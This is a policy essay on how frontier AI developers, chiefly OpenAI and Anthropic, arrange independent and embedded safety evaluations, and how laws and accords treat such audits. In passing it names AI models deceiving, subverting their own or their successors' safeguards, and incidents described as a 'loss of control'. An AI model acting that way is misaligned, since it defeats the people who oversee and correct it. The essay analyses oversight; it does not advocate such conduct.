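Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because a new evaluator could not publish a critical finding without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice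 was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a new training method makes a model more capable and also more likely to deceive. An evaluator who isn't allowed to mention the method can warn that the model is deceptive, but other developers will not learn which method to avoid.

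OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to one of seven principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but without a deadline the company could postpone an embarrassing report by taking longer to fix the problem.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

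That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Zvi reports that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

The researchers saw a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access the week of the dismissal. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer. Korbak later called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

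Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right about the company's promises. Their statements do not establish that OpenAI dismissed them for supporting outside evaluation. Either way, their former colleagues may now tell evaluators less. In a public letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, the researchers asked for protection from retaliation as well as broad access and independent control of findings.

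### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Most of the work concerns alignment, which means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Assessor | Scope and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards; six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
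| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
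| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, by embedded researchers | Internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. The group will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the group's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential.

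OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Suppose five of 200 employees know about a problem. If Apollo picked 20 at random, it would have about a 41 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five. If OpenAI picked the 20, the chance could be much higher, because the company knows who worked on what, or it could be zero, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

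Apollo also cannot publish something on an employee's word alone. If an employee mentioned that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or get a formal statement from OpenAI before reporting it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, and a reported refusal gives readers some warning, but they might never learn about the monitor.

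Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

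The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because the public cannot test those models. The committee will have a second source for these models because it will receive the unredacted findings, but regulators, customers and the public will still have only OpenAI's own figures.

METR's study is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The study instead covers one training run, OpenAI's largest, within which METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. A thorough study could reveal a lot about that run, but it would not show whether similar problems occurred in others.

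Goodfire's work is the least like an independent evaluation. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models process information internally, and its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Zvi compares this to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence of mind, but finding faults for a developer to fix is different from telling the public how serious they are.

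#### Criticism and replies

Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-like access. Nathan Calvin called the METR agreement extremely narrow, though he thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had too much say over what the assessors investigated. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.

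Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported OpenAI's replies. The company said that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

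OpenAI is right that this arrangement goes well beyond testing a finished model from outside. That would be a fair description of a pilot, but Altman had not promised a pilot. Someone who can speak only to approved staff, cannot read the company's messages and must leave after six weeks does not have ordinary employee access.

The limits on access may affect the results. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers were concerned Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. The outlet is minor and the pilot is unfinished, so the report is weak evidence of what Apollo will conclude. But a result such as "we found no subversion" would be hard to interpret if the assessors could not look where subversion was most likely.

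### How the arrangements meet the five conditions

No arrangement meets all five of the conditions of independence. The table compares them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What evaluators see | Who controls publication | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early reviews | METR and the developer, by agreement | No AI company money to METR | What the developer shares | Developer, for reports needing approval | Nothing fixed in advance |
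| Frontier Risk Report | METR and the companies, by agreement | No AI company money to METR | Top internal models and non-public information | METR, after redactions; silent exit possible | Nothing fixed in advance |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI admits the investigators | No AI company money to METR | Transcripts, over six days | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | Nothing fixed in advance |
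| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | "Comparable to an employee's" | Terms unsettled at the announcement | No announced penalty |
| OpenAI's November pilots | OpenAI | No payment to METR or Transluce | Agreed models, data and staff | Assessors, with OpenAI's redactions | No announced penalty; a board committee sees Transluce's full report |

Access and payment have improved the most. Transluce and METR can criticise OpenAI without losing a fee. But both need OpenAI's agreement for their next project, and that agreement may matter more to them than money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

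The way evaluators are chosen has changed least. An outside body could assign them and pay them from a central pool, as in the Gujarat experiment. The AI companies would fund the pool. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organisations are qualified, and one trained to look for deception may not know how to test a safeguard against hackers.

The lack of consequences is harder to fix by agreement. None of the published terms requires a company to delay a model after a bad finding. Zvi points out that none of the four November studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic included this kind of check in its description of embedded evaluation, so Accenture's reports could be more useful on that question, even though Accenture is less independent.

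### A proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where "frontier" means the most advanced general-purpose AI. Auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against agreed standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including internal use of models, information security and how managers make safety decisions.

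Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which are levels of confidence that readers can place in an audit. The lowest involves auditing particular systems over a limited period. The highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They acknowledge that the highest levels need technical work before anyone can use them.

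The levels are useful because "audited" can cover very different amounts of checking. An auditor who assumes the company's logs are complete may give good assurance about a careless company but very little about a dishonest one. In OpenAI's November pilots, the assessors examine selected questions over limited periods and depend on the company for data, so the pilots are closer to the bottom of this scale than the top.

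Higher levels also bring risks. An auditor with continuous access to code and models is a target for thieves, and a company may take a certificate as a reason to stop looking for problems. Even with a perfect audit under this proposal, some figures, such as counts of past incidents, would still have a single source.

### What laws and accords require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026, is voluntary. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text does not explain how to do it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November pilots support its commitments under the accord. Without a specified method, a much narrower exercise than these pilots might also qualify.

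Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers can do this themselves. But the European Commission, which has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, can also carry out its own evaluation, appoint independent experts and demand access to a model. These powers let it create a second source of data, if it chooses to use them. The duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

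The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, goes further. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing them internally. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could matter while there are so few evaluators.

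Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028. California legislators have proposed rules for the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers some legal protection if they obtained a certificate. Developers could have picked a lenient certifier, so the state would have needed to supervise the certifiers closely. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. The FRONTIER Act is a federal proposal that Congress has not passed.

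| Rule | Results that would still have one source |
|---|---|
| White House accord | Any result that a company does not choose to open to outsiders |
| EU AI Act | The developer's own test results, unless the Commission repeats them; most results about internal-only models |
| EU code of practice | Incidents, staff surveys and other results outside the independent model tests |
| Illinois audits | All results not otherwise checked before 2028; afterwards, any result that auditors verify only from the company's records |
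| SB 813 (2025 version) | Results of developers that do not seek a certificate, and results that the certifier accepts without repeating the test |
| AB 1405 (2025 version) | Any result that no other rule requires an auditor to check |
| FRONTIER Act, unless it passes | The same results as now |

Outsiders can also seek a company's records through the courts. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI's pilot assessors have to ask the company for any records outside their agreed scope, but a state that sues can ask a judge to order the company to produce them.
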